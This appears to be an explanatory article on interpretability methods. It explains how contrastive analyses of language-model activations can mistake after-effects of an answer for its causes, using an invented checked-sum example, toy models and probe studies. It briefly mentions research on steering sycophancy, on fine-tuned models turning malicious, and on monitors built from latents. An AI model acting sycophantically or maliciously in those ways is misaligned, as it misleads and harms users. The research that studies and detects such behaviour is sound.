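# Telling the causes of a language model's answer from its after-effects in contrastive analyses

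## What contrastive methods compare and why the result can mislead

Contrastive analysis is an interpretability method for finding the causes of a language model's behaviour in its internal computations. A researcher gathers cases in which the model behaves one way and cases in which it behaves another, records the model's internal activity in both, and looks for whatever differs most. The method is appealing largely because it takes few resources and needs no prior theory of the behaviour. But researchers can mistake the effects of an answer for its causes, because once the answer is determined, it changes much of the computation that follows. Those later changes separate the two groups as reliably as the causes do, sometimes more so.

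### From input text to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention lets each token position draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention and the MLP both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

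*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds to it, so it works as a shared channel between layers. *Talking Heads* found that some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. Each recorded activation is therefore identified by a layer $\ell$ and a token position $j$.

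After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again with that token as part of the input. An event at layer 20 can affect higher layers at the same position and at later ones. If it helps determine the next token, it can also affect every layer, including the lowest, from that token's position onward. So a feature in an early layer may be an after-effect if it occurs late enough in the text.

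Single numbers in these vectors seldom have a clear meaning. Researchers look instead for features, directions in the activation space that stand for something. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary unit $i$, called a latent, and $f_i$ is that latent's activation, which is zero for nearly all latents at any one time. Dictionaries have from about sixteen thousand to a few million latents. The SAE's training objective favors accurate reconstruction of $h$ with few active latents and does not measure what causes what.

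The latents come without names, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and proposes a label, sometimes also checking which output tokens the latent's direction favours. A label based on passages is a hypothesis about when the latent is active. The subtitle of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) distinguishes a label that names "an activation regime" from one that names "a causal axis".

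### The recipe and its variants

Most contrastive studies of language models follow the same course:

1. Choose two groups of cases, such as answers that show the behaviour and answers that do not.
2. Run the model on both and record its activations at a chosen layer, either at one token position or pooled over several.
3. Subtract the average activation of one group from that of the other, or pass the activations through an SAE and compute an effect size for each latent.
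4. Rank the latents by the size of the difference.
5. Interpret the ones at the top.

The effect size is commonly Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages measured in units of the spread within the groups. For latent $i$, with average activations $\bar a_i^{1}$ and $\bar a_i^{2}$ in groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and standard deviations $s_i^{1}$ and $s_i^{2}$,

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{1} - \bar a_i^{2}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)(s_i^{1})^2 + (n_2-1)(s_i^{2})^2}{n_1+n_2-2}}$$

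A latent that averages 4 in one group and 1 in the other, with a pooled standard deviation of 1.5, has $d = 2$. One that averages 40 and 10, with a standard deviation of 30, has $d = 1$, although the raw gap is ten times as wide. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 counts as a large effect. Dividing by the standard deviation lets a researcher compare latents that operate on different scales, but it also gives higher scores to latents whose values vary little within each group.

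The simplest variant skips the SAE and keeps the difference in means as a single direction. Researchers then use it for steering, adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs. The direction isolates the concept of interest only if the two groups differ in nothing else. According to *AutoLexSteer* (2026), they also tend to differ in length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and the framing of the task. The direction includes all of these differences. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that such a direction is usually a broad mixture of topics, which its method could split into several components that are each more consistent.

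Contrastive activation addition is a paired version of the same idea, and the pairing removes many of these accidental differences. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, took multiple-choice questions with two options and made two copies of each, one ending in the letter that matches a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other ending in the opposite letter. They read the residual stream at that letter, subtracted, and averaged over the dataset:

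$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in\mathcal D} \big[a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n)\big]$$

where $p$ is the question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the two letters, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. Adding $v$ at every position after the prompt shifted the model's multiple-choice answers on all the behaviours they tried. As a steering method, then, it did its job. As evidence about how the model chooses an answer it has an odd property. The researchers supplied the letter, and because attention only looks backwards, the activations before the letter are identical in the two copies. Everything in $v$ comes from the model's processing of an answer already on the page. Panickssery and colleagues were alert to part of this: they noted that the activations always separate by letter, A from B, and they checked that the activations separated by behaviour as well, which began about a third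 of the way through the layers.

Ranking SAE latents gives a list of candidates that a person can read, whereas a difference in means gives only one direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out the standard form of this ranking in order to test it. They compared text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that does not, took each latent's highest activation anywhere in a passage, computed Cohen's $d$, and kept the top 100 latents. They worried that such latents respond to words like "Wait" and "But", which are common in reasoning text, and not to the reasoning. Taking the maximum over a passage also discards where the latent was active, although the position is one of the few clues to whether the activation came before or after the answer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* averaged over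 the positions of the model's own reply, so its averages include any effects of the model's earlier words on its later ones.

A last variant compares two models instead of two sets of prompts. Researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on a small dataset), then run the old and new versions on the same text. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had turned malicious on unrelated questions after training on bad advice. They ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen, steered the model with the top thousand, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. Using the ranking only to choose which latents to test by steering is much safer than treating the top-ranked latents as the explanation.

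Comparing models on identical prompts rules out differences in the input, but the result can still reflect more than the behaviour under study. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of ordinary web text. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though this text gave the model no occasion to show the trained behaviour.

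### An invented example: the checked sum

In an invented example, a user gives a model an addition with a claimed total and asks whether it is right or wrong. The model correctly answers "wrong" to "47 + 38 = 95" (the total is 85). A researcher collects 500 false sums that the model called wrong and 500 true sums that it called right. The researcher records the residual stream at a fairly late layer, at the last token before the reply, and ranks the SAE latents by Cohen's $d$. Three latents stand out, labelled "say wrong" ($d = 4$), "correcting someone" ($d = 3$) and "digits do not match" ($d = 1.5$).

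Suppose the model works as follows. While it processes the claimed total, middle layers compare the digits with the total they have computed, and if the sum is false, the feature "digits do not match" becomes active. Attention carries that signal to the last token of the prompt, where it helps determine the verdict. In later layers, the verdict activates "say wrong", which raises the probability of the token "wrong". The verdict also activates "correcting someone", which prepares the polite tone of the next sentence, where the model gives the correct total. Of these three features, only "digits do not match" helped determine the answer, so it is an upstream cause. "Say wrong" is an answer-carrying feature because it passes a settled answer to the output. "Correcting someone" is a trace, a by-product whose removal would not change the verdict.

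These latents all differ between the groups because the researcher sorted the cases by the answer, so anything that reliably follows from the answer will differ too, whatever its role. The cases in one group also share arithmetic errors, so the mismatch latent appears as well, but the calculation gives it no extra weight for coming earlier.

Ranking latents by effect size can put the after-effects above the cause, because the spread of activations within each group enters the denominator of $d$. A sum may be false because of a dropped carry, an off-by-one error or swapped digits, and a mismatch latent may respond strongly to some of these errors and weakly to others. Its activations then vary widely within the group of false sums, which makes its denominator larger. The verdict is the same word all 500 times, so latents that depend only on the verdict have nearly constant activations in each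 group and a small denominator.

The SAE may tilt the result in the same direction before anyone ranks anything. Ma and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which an activation is $h = a v_1 + b g$, where $v_1$ is a fixed cue direction and $g$ is random variation spread over $k-1$ other directions. With a sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$, the expected energy that the sparse code recovers from the varied part is at most

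$$b^2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

This shrinks exponentially as the number of directions grows, while the single cue is comparatively easy to keep. They had recurring words in mind and offer the model as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how SAEs train. Still, a verdict that always takes the same form resembles the cue, and the many ways of getting a sum wrong resemble the varied part. If the analogy holds, an SAE would tend to give the verdict its own clean latent and scatter or lose some of the evidence.

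Some evidence suggests that real models contain a stage like the one "say wrong" represents. In *For What Reason?* (2026), a Llama model that had to complete a sentence with either "able" or "unable" appeared to settle the choice in its middle layers and mostly pass it on in the later ones. A contrast recorded in those later layers would pick up a lot of signal from an answer that was already settled.

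Collecting more sums would not help. "Say wrong" and "correcting someone" rise and fall with the verdict in all 1,000 cases, so the records include no case of one without the other. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) describe the general problem in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Two different computations can produce the same recorded activations and outputs, yet respond differently when someone edits an activation in a direction along which the recorded cases never varied. Without further assumptions about the model, no score calculated from the records alone, whether a correlation, a difference in means or a rank test, can determine even the sign of such an edit's effect.

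### What a mistake costs

Someone who wants to know only what the model has concluded can use the "say wrong" latent, since it reflects a settled answer. But a monitor for false sums built on the "correcting someone" latent would do well on the researcher's thousand cases and miss the false sums that the model itself fails to detect, which are the ones the monitor is needed for. In those cases, the model never reaches the verdict of "wrong" that would activate the latent. The monitor would also raise an alarm whenever the model corrected somebody's spelling.

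The latents that best reveal a concept may not be the ones that drive a model's answer. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the SAE latents that a truth-detecting probe weighted most with those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. The top hundred on each list shared twelve latents. Removing latents that mattered only to the probe changed about 6 per cent of the answers, while removing equally large sets from the overlap changed 13 to 27 per cent. Removing the probe-only latents also moved the probe's own reading about five times as far as removing the overlap sets did. The result covers one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, on one task, but a developer who relied on the probe's weights there would have spent most of their effort on latents with little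 influence on the answer.

Suppression fails in a different way. Suppose the model in the invented example has begun to reject true sums, and a developer responds by subtracting "say wrong" from its activations. The model says "wrong" less often, so the problem appears fixed. But the model still compares the digits incorrectly, and it may express the result as "incorrect" or "not quite", or make the same error later when it checks a step in a longer calculation. The change also makes the model less reliable on false sums, because it still detects the mismatch but is now less likely to report it.

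## What makes a feature upstream of an answer

Subtracting the "say wrong" feature from the invented model changes its replies but doesn't fix its faulty comparison of the digits. A feature can therefore affect the output without having helped to determine the answer. Distinguishing such features from the causes of an answer requires a definition of cause that specifies what a researcher changes and where they look for the result.

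### Cause defined by intervention

The standard definition of a cause in causal inference distinguishes observing a variable from setting it. For example, a barometer reading predicts storms, but turning the needle doesn't start one. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) states the definition for brain recordings, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others: $A$ is a cause of $B$ if the distribution of $B$ depends on the value that someone forces on $A$. The notation $do(A=a)$ marks a forced value.

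*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to a language model's refusals. The question of association is whether an activation goes together with refusal, which can be answered from recorded data. The question of intervention is whether forcing the activation to another value changes how often the model refuses. The counterfactual question, which is harder still, is whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different. Evidence for one kind of claim does not support the next. For instance, an activation may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that drives both.

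For neural networks, the usual measure of an intervention is the indirect effect, which Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write as

$$\text{IE} = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(do(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

The researcher runs the model on input $x$ and measures some quantity $m$, then runs it again on the same input with feature $V$ forced from its natural value $v$ to another value $v'$, and takes the difference in $m$. Most studies choose an $m$ that depends on the output, such as the probability of the token "wrong". But $m$ can be any number, including the value of another variable inside the model, and the choice of $m$ determines what the experiment can show.

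### Affecting the output and settling the answer

The commitment point is the layer and token position after which changing the evidence no longer changes the answer. Let $Y$ be the output and $D$ the decision, meaning the answer as it stands at the commitment point. A feature affects the output if forcing it to a new value changes $Y$, and it is upstream of the decision if forcing it changes $D$. An upstream feature will normally affect the output too, because the output depends on the decision. But a feature can affect the output without being upstream, as the "say wrong" feature does when forcing it changes $Y$ but not $D$.

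Many experiments measure only $Y$. Tiwari and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely and removed latents at layer 20, at the last token before the reply. Removing 16 latents that both the truth probe and the model's answer were sensitive to changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. They take this consistent direction as a sign of causal control over the output. It is good evidence of that, but removing a feature that merely carried the answer "True" to the output would also push answers towards "False". Earlier work had found the model's instructed answer easiest to read at around layer 21, so some of these latents may well have carried an answer that earlier layers had determined.

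A feature can control the output even when the prompt contains no question. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave each latent in two Gemma models an output score. They amplified the latent while the model processed the neutral words "In my experience," and measured how much this promoted the tokens the latent's direction favours. A latent for "hair" at layer 22 scored 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. The score helps in choosing latents to steer with, but a high score does not explain why a model would mention hair without steering.

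Arad and colleagues also gave each latent an input score, which is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that its direction also favours. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third showed the reverse. Both scores were low in the middle layers. A feature such as "digits do not match" could easily fall in this middle group, since it need not correspond to any particular word in the question or the reply. A search that keeps only latents with a clear link to input or output words might therefore discard the upstream causes.

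### Five kinds of feature that a contrast returns

Features can differ between two groups of answers for at least five reasons. The arrows show what influences what:

- Upstream cause: evidence → feature → decision → output.
- Answer-carrying feature: decision → feature → output.
- Trace: decision → feature, with no path from the feature to the output.
- Input correlate that the model ignores: the feature follows some property of the inputs that happens to accompany the evidence in the sample, and the decision does not depend on it.
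- Parallel effect of a common cause: feature ← evidence → decision, with no path from the feature to the decision.

The checked sum already gave examples of the first three: "digits do not match", "say wrong" and "correcting someone". As an example of an input correlate, suppose that the researcher's false sums contain more three-digit numbers than the true ones. A latent for large numbers will then differ between the groups, even if the size of the numbers does not affect the model's verdict. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) lists this among the known failings of probes, which it describes as detecting correlations that the network does not use.

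As an example of a parallel effect, suppose the mismatch feature also activates a latent that marks the column containing the error. That information would be useful if the user asked where the sum went wrong, but the verdict does not depend on it.

Weichwald and colleagues use Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or they share a cause. Traces, input correlates and parallel effects all share a cause with the output, but the cause differs. The shared cause is the decision itself for a trace and something earlier in the model for a parallel effect. An input correlate is associated with the output because of how the researcher collected the cases, so a better-balanced sample removes the association.

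Balancing the sample does not remove a parallel effect, because the model's own computation links that effect to the evidence. A parallel effect can be distinguished from a trace in cases where the model's verdict contradicts the evidence. If the model detects the mismatch but still answers "right", the error-column latent (a parallel effect) is active and the "correcting someone" latent (a trace) is not.

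These kinds describe a feature's role in producing a particular answer, and one feature can have several roles. Mueller and colleagues point out that anything in the middle of a causal chain is the effect of what comes before it and a cause of what follows. The feature "digits do not match" is an effect of the claimed total. It could also raise the probability of "wrong" through a second path that does not pass through the verdict.

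A feature whose removal changes nothing could still be any of several of these kinds. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a probe for correctness reached 66 per cent accuracy, and removing the information it used changed only 1.5 per cent of predictions, or 5.5 per cent in a relaxed version of the test. The paper interprets the information as largely epiphenomenal, a by-product without much influence. That would fit a trace, an input correlate or a parallel effect equally well. The probe was also weak, since always guessing the more common class would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. The removal may therefore have taken out little information about correctness.

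### A toy model with numbers

A model with three variables shows how a trace can rank above a cause. The evidence $c$ follows a standard normal distribution. The decision $d$ is 1 if $c$ exceeds 0 and 0 otherwise. The trace is $r = 2d + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with standard deviation 0.2. The output depends on $d$ alone.

A researcher who knows none of this sorts the cases by output and compares the groups. Among cases with output 1, the evidence is the positive half of a normal distribution, whose mean is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$. The other group has mean $-0.80$, so the gap is about 1.60. The standard deviation within each group is $\sqrt{1 - 2/\pi} \approx 0.60$. The effect sizes are therefore

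$$d_c = \frac{1.60}{0.60} \approx 2.65, \qquad d_r = \frac{2}{0.2} = 10$$

where $d_c$ and $d_r$ are values of Cohen's $d$ and not decisions. The trace has nearly four times the effect size of the cause. Yet setting $r$ to zero changes no output, and neither does adding any amount to it. Setting $c$ to zero makes every decision 0, which changes the output in half of all cases. Adding 1 to $c$ changes the 34 per cent of cases in which the evidence lay between $-1$ and 0.

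As in the checked sum, the trace ranks higher because it varies less within each group. With noise above about 0.76, the trace would rank below the cause, although its causal role would be the same. The sign of $c$ gives the right output every time, so $c$ predicts the output no worse than the trace does.

The toy model can include the other three kinds. The decision reaches the output through an answer-carrying feature $a = 2d + \varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon'$ is separate noise of the same size, and the output is 1 when $a$ exceeds 1. A parallel effect equals $c$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. An ignored input property has a correlation of 0.6 with $c$ in the researcher's sample.

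| Feature | Mean gap | Cohen's $d$ | Outputs changed by setting it to zero | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence $c$ (upstream cause) | 1.60 | 2.65 | 50% | 50% |
| Answer-carrying feature $a$ | 2.00 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Trace $r$ | 2.00 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Parallel effect | 1.60 | 2.04 | 0% | 0% |
| Ignored input property | 0.96 | 1.09 | 0% | 0% |

The contrast gives the trace and the answer-carrying feature the same score. Ablation distinguishes these two, but ablating the answer-carrying feature changes as many outputs as ablating the evidence. Only the last column, which requires measuring the decision itself, identifies the upstream cause. In a real model, researchers don't know $d$, so they have to estimate where and when the answer becomes fixed.

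### What layer and token order can rule out

Within a fixed text, a feature can affect only later layers, at its own token position or later ones. A feature that first arises after the commitment point cannot have helped determine the answer, however large its effect size.

A feature that appears before the answer may still have little influence on it. According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), every feature has some effect on each feature in later layers at the same or later tokens, but the vast majority of these effects are weak and unimportant. Order alone therefore can't show which features are important causes. For example, the latent for large numbers could arise in the second layer, long before the verdict, and still contribute almost nothing to it.

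A feature may also arise in an earlier layer than the one where a researcher records it. Because layers add to the residual stream, a signal from layer 8 may still be present at layer 25. A "digits do not match" feature found in a late layer is therefore not necessarily an after-effect. To use order as evidence, the researcher needs to find the earliest layer and position where the feature appears.

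Token position can matter as much as layer. In *For What Reason?*, the choice between "able" and "unable" depended on whether the sentence contained "so" or "yet". Replacing the activations at that connective with those from a run on the opposite kind of sentence changed the ending when done in early to middle layers, but not in later ones. In the Llama model, the same replacement at the final token had little effect until about layer 15. A late-layer feature at the connective may therefore come too late to affect the ending, even though features in the same layer at the final token still affect it.

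A feature's layer is at best a rough guide to whether it is upstream of an answer. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) replaced Dallas with Oakland in prompts about state capitals, among other tests. Features that carried over between such prompts had a mean layer of 6.3, while features that promoted a specific output word had a mean layer of 16.4. These averages fit the idea that answer-carrying features come late, but they do not establish what any single feature does.

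### How a trace becomes a cause of later tokens

The one-way rule does not cover a reply in progress, because each word the model writes becomes part of its input. The grammatical-number paper notes that a language model's architecture does not robustly distinguish words the model has written from words a user has typed.

A trace can influence the rest of the reply by helping to select a later word, which then enters the input. Attention at later positions can also draw directly on the trace at the position where it arose. In the checked sum, "correcting someone" is a trace of the verdict and has no influence on the word "wrong", but it is an upstream cause of the tone because it helps produce the polite sentence that follows.

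Researchers therefore need to name the token whose choice they are studying. A researcher who removes the "correcting someone" latent and scores the whole reply will find an effect, and may wrongly count the latent as a cause of the verdict. When a model reasons in writing before answering, a researcher can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a cause of the answer as an after-effect. A latent that is only a by-product of a word in the third step had no influence on that word, but it may determine the fifth step and therefore the final answer.

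Weichwald and colleagues handle the same problem in experiments where a subject's response serves as the next stimulus. They give each variable a time, so a stimulus at $t_0$ leads to brain activity at $t_1$, a response at $t_2$ and a new stimulus at $t_3$. The equivalent for a language model is to label each feature with a layer and token position, and each answer with a token.

### The precedent in neuroscience

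Neuroscientists have debated this question for decades, because some sensory neurons fire differently before different choices even when the stimulus is identical. They measure the link by choice probability, which is roughly how often an observer could predict the choice from the neuron's firing, with 0.5 as chance. Nienborg and Cumming (2009), in *Decision-related activity in sensory neurons reflects more than a neuron's causal effect*, tested whether such activity simply causes the choice. They recorded neurons in the visual area V2 while two monkeys judged whether a flickering pattern of dots was near or far. The monkeys relied mostly on the early part of each two-second trial, so if the link were purely causal, choice probability should have fallen later in the trial, but it levelled off. Larger rewards made the monkeys use the stimulus more, which should have raised choice probability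 but lowered it. The neurons' sensitivity also changed with the choice by more than a purely causal link could explain. Nienborg and Cumming concluded that signals from elsewhere in the brain, such as an expectation or the decision itself, were altering the sensory neurons' activity. They also acknowledged that some neurons might have no role in the choice and merely be correlated with others that did.

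*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) describes a close biological counterpart to the toy model. Monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and neurons in area LIP had a mean choice probability of 0.70, compared with 0.54 in area MT. Silencing MT with a drug reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent, while silencing LIP reduced it by a statistically insignificant 3.7 per cent. The monkeys could therefore do without LIP, the area more strongly linked to their choices, although Katz and colleagues allow that other areas may have performed the same function in parallel. In *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas*, Parker (2013) warns more generally that the size of a neuron's choice signal is not a reliable guide to its contribution, because the size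 depends mainly on how closely the neuron's firing follows that of other neurons.

Weichwald and colleagues trace part of the problem to experimental design. In a stimulus-based design, the researcher randomizes the stimulus and looks for brain activity that differs, which must be an effect of the stimulus. In a response-based design, the researcher sorts the recordings by what the subject did. Activity that differs may be a cause of the response, but a hidden common cause might explain both. Activity that does not differ is not a cause, provided that no two influences cancel exactly. A contrast sorted by a model's answers is response-based, so it has the same ambiguity. Randomizing whether the sums are true or false would remove accidental input correlates, but it would not isolate upstream causes, because the verdict and its traces are also effects of the sum.

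In one respect, causes are easier to separate from after-effects in a language model than in a brain. Brain areas send signals back to one another during a decision, so a sensory neuron's activity can reflect a choice that it also helped cause. Wimmer, Compte and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory integration dynamics in a hierarchical network explains choice probabilities*, simulated such a loop and found a causal component that faded while a feedback component grew. A language model has no such loop within its processing of a single token. Feedback can enter only through later positions, so the researcher knows where to look for it.

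### Expected results for each kind

Ablation and order tests divide the five kinds differently. Ablation separates features the output depends on from those it does not. In one version of the order test, the researcher changes the evidence while holding the settled answer fixed and checks whether the feature changes. A feature that depends on the evidence only through the answer should not change.

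The table assumes that the researcher can measure the settled answer and that an intervention affects only one feature. In practice, another feature may take over the role of one the researcher has removed, and a strong enough intervention can disrupt almost any output. When Arad and colleagues steered strongly with an early latent for the word "primary", the model repeated "school" over and over.

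| Kind of feature | Contrast sorted by answer | Ablation | Steering | Order test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream cause | Differs, perhaps modestly if the evidence varies in strength | Can change the settled answer and the output | Can change the settled answer and the output | Changes with the evidence while the answer is fixed |
| Answer-carrying feature | Differs, often strongly | Can change the output but not the settled answer | Can change the output but not the settled answer | Stays the same |
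| Trace | Differs, often strongly | Leaves this answer alone; may change later tokens | Leaves this answer alone; may change later tokens | Stays the same |
| Input correlate that the model ignores | Differs until the researcher balances the groups | Changes neither | Changes neither | Changes only with its own input property |
| Parallel effect of a common cause | Differs even in balanced groups | Changes neither | Changes neither | Changes with the evidence while the answer is fixed |

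## Finding where the answer is settled

A researcher can use the order of events as evidence only after working out when the model's answer was settled. For a one-word reply, such as whether a sum is correct, the answer is settled in one of the layers at the last token of the prompt. If the model first writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought, the answer may be settled before the first word of the reasoning, halfway through, or in the last sentence.

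Researchers estimate the commitment point in three ways. They train a probe to predict the final answer from earlier activations, cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once, or change the evidence partway and see whether the answer changes too. Only the third method follows the definition of the commitment point. Probes and forced answers are easier to obtain, but either can place the point too early or too late.

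### Predicting the answer from earlier activations

To use a probe, a researcher runs the model on many questions, records the activations at one layer and position, and labels each recording with the answer the model eventually gave. The researcher trains a classifier on some of the questions, tests it on the rest, and repeats this for other layers and positions. The earliest position where the classifier does well is the estimate of where the answer is settled. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

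In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used such probes to study tool use. They gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests along with descriptions of software tools, and each model either called a tool or replied without one. Just before the first token of reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The score then fell to a low about 5 per cent of the way through the reasoning and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final probes agreed in more than 80 per cent of cases.

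The dip may mean that the model reconsidered its answer while reasoning, or that the information had moved to tokens the probe was not reading. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Theater* that ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance at predicting the multiple-choice answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from points within their reasoning. Attention probes, which learn to combine the activations of many tokens, succeeded on the same task. A probe that is too weak therefore makes the commitment point appear later than it is.

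Using attention probes, Boppana and colleagues could read a model's final answer earlier on easier questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes' accuracy was high from the start of the reasoning. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, it began near chance and rose gradually. Answers also tended to be readable earlier in larger models.

A good probe can err in the other direction and place the decision too early, because the causes of an answer also predict it. In the toy model of the previous section, a probe on the evidence would score 1 before any decision exists. The same problem can arise in the tool-use benchmark When2Call, where some requests come with no tools. An activation that encodes the empty list would predict that the model won't call a tool, even if the model has not yet begun to decide whether to call one.

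### Comparing a probe with the text alone

Researchers can check whether a probe detects more than is already in the text by training a second classifier on the text alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's decision at four points in its reasoning, and the AUROC stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 for the first three quarters, above the chance level of 0.5. A text-only baseline scored 0.631, which was statistically indistinguishable, so the early probe scores are not evidence that the activations contained information about the decision beyond what was in the text. The probe reached 0.976 only at the end of the reasoning, where the activations may contain information copied from the explanation the model had just written.

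In *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a text baseline beat a probe of the model's activations. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B-it written descriptions of small branching graphs, and the model chose between two first moves, A and B. The probe had to use the activations at the last token before the reply to pick, from six candidates, a state two steps along the branch that the model did not choose. Sion tested it on 293 pairs of related graphs and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right on both. Under a plan fixed in advance, the probe scored 0.020, close to the 0.028 expected from guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's own choice scored 0.195.

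That baseline suits a question about the unchosen branch. To study the choice itself, the researcher has to leave it out of the baseline, or the comparison is meaningless.

The low score also reflects the probe's own limits, since Sion later found that the probe could not reliably identify even labels stated in the prompt. A better design reached 0.688 in exploratory tests, but elimination can also explain that result. Only two states lay at the relevant depth, and a control that identified the chosen one and picked the other scored 0.818. An earlier version of the task had an even simpler shortcut, since the target in all 300 pilot graphs was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

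Linear probes recovered the choice between A and B much more easily, scoring about 0.97 to 1.00 depending on the layer. Sion cautions that "pre-output" means only that the recording precedes the reply, and that the model's internal state may already have determined the answer by then.

A probe can beat a text-only baseline without having found the model's decision, because the baseline only controls for what is obvious from the wording. The probe may be detecting something the model computed on the way to its answer. In the checked sum, a probe that reads the "digits do not match" feature would easily beat most simple text classifiers, since they cannot add, even though that feature arises before the verdict.

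### Cutting the reasoning short

In forced answering, the researcher stops the reasoning after some step, adds an instruction to answer immediately, and records the result. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point under this procedure as

$$c(y;x) = \min\{t : F(x, y_{1:t}) = a^{\star}(x)\}$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{1:t}$ is the first $t$ steps of the reasoning, $F$ is the forced answer, and $a^{\star}$ is the correct answer. A contrastive study of errors would replace $a^{\star}$ with the answer the model eventually gave, since wrong answers have causes as well.

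The first match may be luck, since a model that guesses at random among four options will match its later answer a quarter of the time. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts an answer as settled at the first checkpoint from which that option ranks top until the end. By that rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of the reasoning in an average of 33.8 per cent of its errors.

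Estimates of this kind vary greatly with the task:

- *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer at every reasoning step. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the answer never differed from the one the model gave without reasoning.
- In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual one on 67 per cent of test questions.
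- On grade-school mathematics problems, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that two Qwen models could give fewer than 5 per cent of their eventually correct answers after only the first step.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the answer's probability at each reasoning step and found that it often jumped in a single step, as the model moved from passing guesses to a stable answer. Later steps did not change the probability. Ending the reasoning at the jump shortened it by up to 55 per cent with negligible loss of performance.

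A model that is forced to answer early may form its answer only after it is told to stop. Boppana and colleagues point out that the model processes several more tokens between the cut and its forced answer, and can use them to combine information from the earlier text. In the checked sum, a model stopped before it has compared the digits could compare them while it reads the instruction to stop. The forced answer would then match the later verdict, and the researcher would conclude that the model settled on its answer earlier than it did. The instruction also puts the model in a situation that its own reasoning would not have produced, which can distort the answer in either direction.

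A more basic limit of forced answering is that the evidence stays the same throughout. Even if further reasoning about that evidence would not change the answer, different evidence might. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measures when the model's preference among the possible answers becomes stable, but does not claim that this preference controls the final answer.

### Changing the evidence partway

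Suppose the model in the invented example reasons in writing about "47 + 38 = 95". After a few sentences, the researcher changes the claimed total to 85 and lets the model continue. If the verdict becomes "right", the model had not yet settled on "wrong". The researcher repeats the test, changing the total later each time, until the change no longer affects the verdict.

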